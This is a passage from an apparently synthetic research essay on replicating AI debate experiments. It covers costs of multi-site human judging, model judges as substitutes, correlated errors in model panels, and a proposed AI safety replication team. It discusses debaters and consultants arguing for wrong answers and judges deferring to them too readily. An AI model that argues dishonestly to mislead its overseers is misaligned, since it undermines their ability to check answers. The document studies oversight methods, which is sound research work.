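- Generating 288 transcripts costs about $1,200, even with 16 drafts of every speech. This assumes the price of 25 cents per session that one small replication paid in total for GPT-4 Turbo.
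- Running the sites takes 40 hours each for ethics approval, setup and recruitment, plus 200 hours of central coordination. That is 440 hours, or $22,000.

The total is about $30,000, most of it for staff. Doubling the number of judges would add $7,200, while splitting the same judges over 12 sites would add $12,000. The extra sites reduce the error more, but only slightly more per dollar. The 20-site version would cost about $75,000.

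Saved transcripts make such a project practical, since 1,440 live debates between people would take nearly 2,900 hours. In the six-site design, 15 people judge each debate from its transcript, so the debaters argue it only once.

### Model judges as substitutes

Researchers can replace the human judges with language models for a few dollars. Kenton and colleagues did this and could therefore compare protocols on far more kinds of question, including coding and images, than any human experiment has covered. The model judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the improvement was smaller than earlier studies had found.

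Model judges also make repeats cheap. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran a reduced version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues with their published code and GPT-4 Turbo in every role. It took about four hours and $60. Each protocol had 40 questions:

| Protocol | Right out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 16 |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 13 |
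| Consultant defends the right answer | 39 |
| Debate | 33 |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 |
| Judge alone, with the story | 34 |

Fleming reports an average accuracy of 57.5% for consultancy, but the two consultancy results add up to 52 right out of 80, or 65%. Debate's advantage is therefore 17.5 points instead of 25, with an interval of about 3 to 32 points if the judgements are independent.

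The replication supports the original finding about model judges, but it has the same weakness. The judge sided with the consultant in 66 of 80 cases, and much of debate's advantage may come from the judge agreeing with the consultant too readily. The replication provides no evidence about the human judges in the original paper, because no people took part.

A team could try to make up for the weaknesses of any one model with a panel of several, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

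k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. This is the number of votes divided by the design effect from the earlier power calculations. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the answer is 2.2, and no number of similar models could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Nine votes on each of 96 stories would total 864, but at this rate they would provide only as much information as about 210 independent votes. Using models from different developers hardly helped, because their errors were almost as strongly correlated as those of models from the same developer. Asking the models to reason step by step made the correlation stronger.

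Other results suggest that the problem is common, but a panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each individual judge. In Kohli's experiments, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. None of these tasks was a debate, so model judges of debates could be more or less correlated.

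People share mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4 to 6 independent votes, about twice as many as the model panel's. However, the right answer in his data was whatever most annotators chose, so most of them could never be wrong together. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a company's paper about its own product, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 specialists which of two web pages had performed better in a real test. They agreed strongly with one another but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their 15 votes were worth about 1.8 independent ones.

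Model judges are still useful before a human experiment for finding questions with a wrong answer key, transcripts in which the dishonest adviser gives up, and errors in the software or analysis. They can also help a team choose between debate prompts. But if models decide which transcripts people will read, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the human results apply only to transcripts that passed the screening. Including a random sample of unscreened transcripts would show how much the screening changes the results.

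Results from model judges cannot establish whether debate helps people, or by how much. Model and human judges responded differently in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, and models can fail in ways that people would not. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. He argues that researchers who use a model to simulate people must first show that its overall responses match those of a defined human population.

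Saved transcripts make that check simple. In the six-site design, model judges could read the same 288 transcripts as the people, and the team could see whether debate helps the models about as much as it helps people, and on the same stories. If it did, model judges would be a reasonable guide to the effects of small changes in the protocol. The team would need to repeat the check for each new judge model and each new subject.

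### Organised replication in AI safety

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post, proposes a permanent team to repeat AI safety research. Its author had applied for funding and planned to start with a summer pilot. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, compare the results with the original ones, and then look for weaknesses such as a poor baseline or an effect that appears in only one model. If the original researchers disagreed with the outcome, the team would publish their comment alongside it.

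The post lists five criteria for choosing papers:

- **Influence.** The paper shapes how people discuss AI safety, or affects policy or the practices of AI companies.
- **Dependence.** Other important research relies on it.
- **Vulnerability.** The result seems unlikely to replicate or to hold more widely.
- **Difficulty.** The team considers how much time and money the replication would take.
- **Recency.** A replication within weeks of publication can help researchers before they build on the result.

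Commenters raised several objections. One asked for an example of an important paper that had gone unquestioned for so long that an early replication would have saved real effort. The author pointed to a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose researchers later acknowledged that parts of their original write-up were misleading. Another commenter suggested that AI companies already test the methods they adopt. The author doubted this and added that outsiders would not benefit from unpublished checks anyway. A third thought that findings attract scrutiny once they become important enough. The author replied that much other work may depend on them by then.

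The author expected most replications to confirm the original with a few minor problems. The post describes plans and gives no results, so it cannot show whether this expectation was right.

The debate experiments do well on most of the criteria. Wen and colleagues have already built on the judgements collected by Khan and colleagues, and the 2023 result might not replicate because it is only just significant. Neither experiment is recent, but saved transcripts would make a replication fairly cheap. The larger obstacle is that the proposed team plans to rebuild experiments in code, whereas a judge experiment also needs ethics approval, recruitment and people at several sites. A partnership with psychologists who already run multi-site projects could provide these.

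Choosing vulnerable papers is a sensible way to find problems, but their failure rate would not describe AI safety research as a whole. The Mechanical Turk replications show how much selection can matter. The replication team could spend part of its budget on randomly chosen papers and report those results separately.
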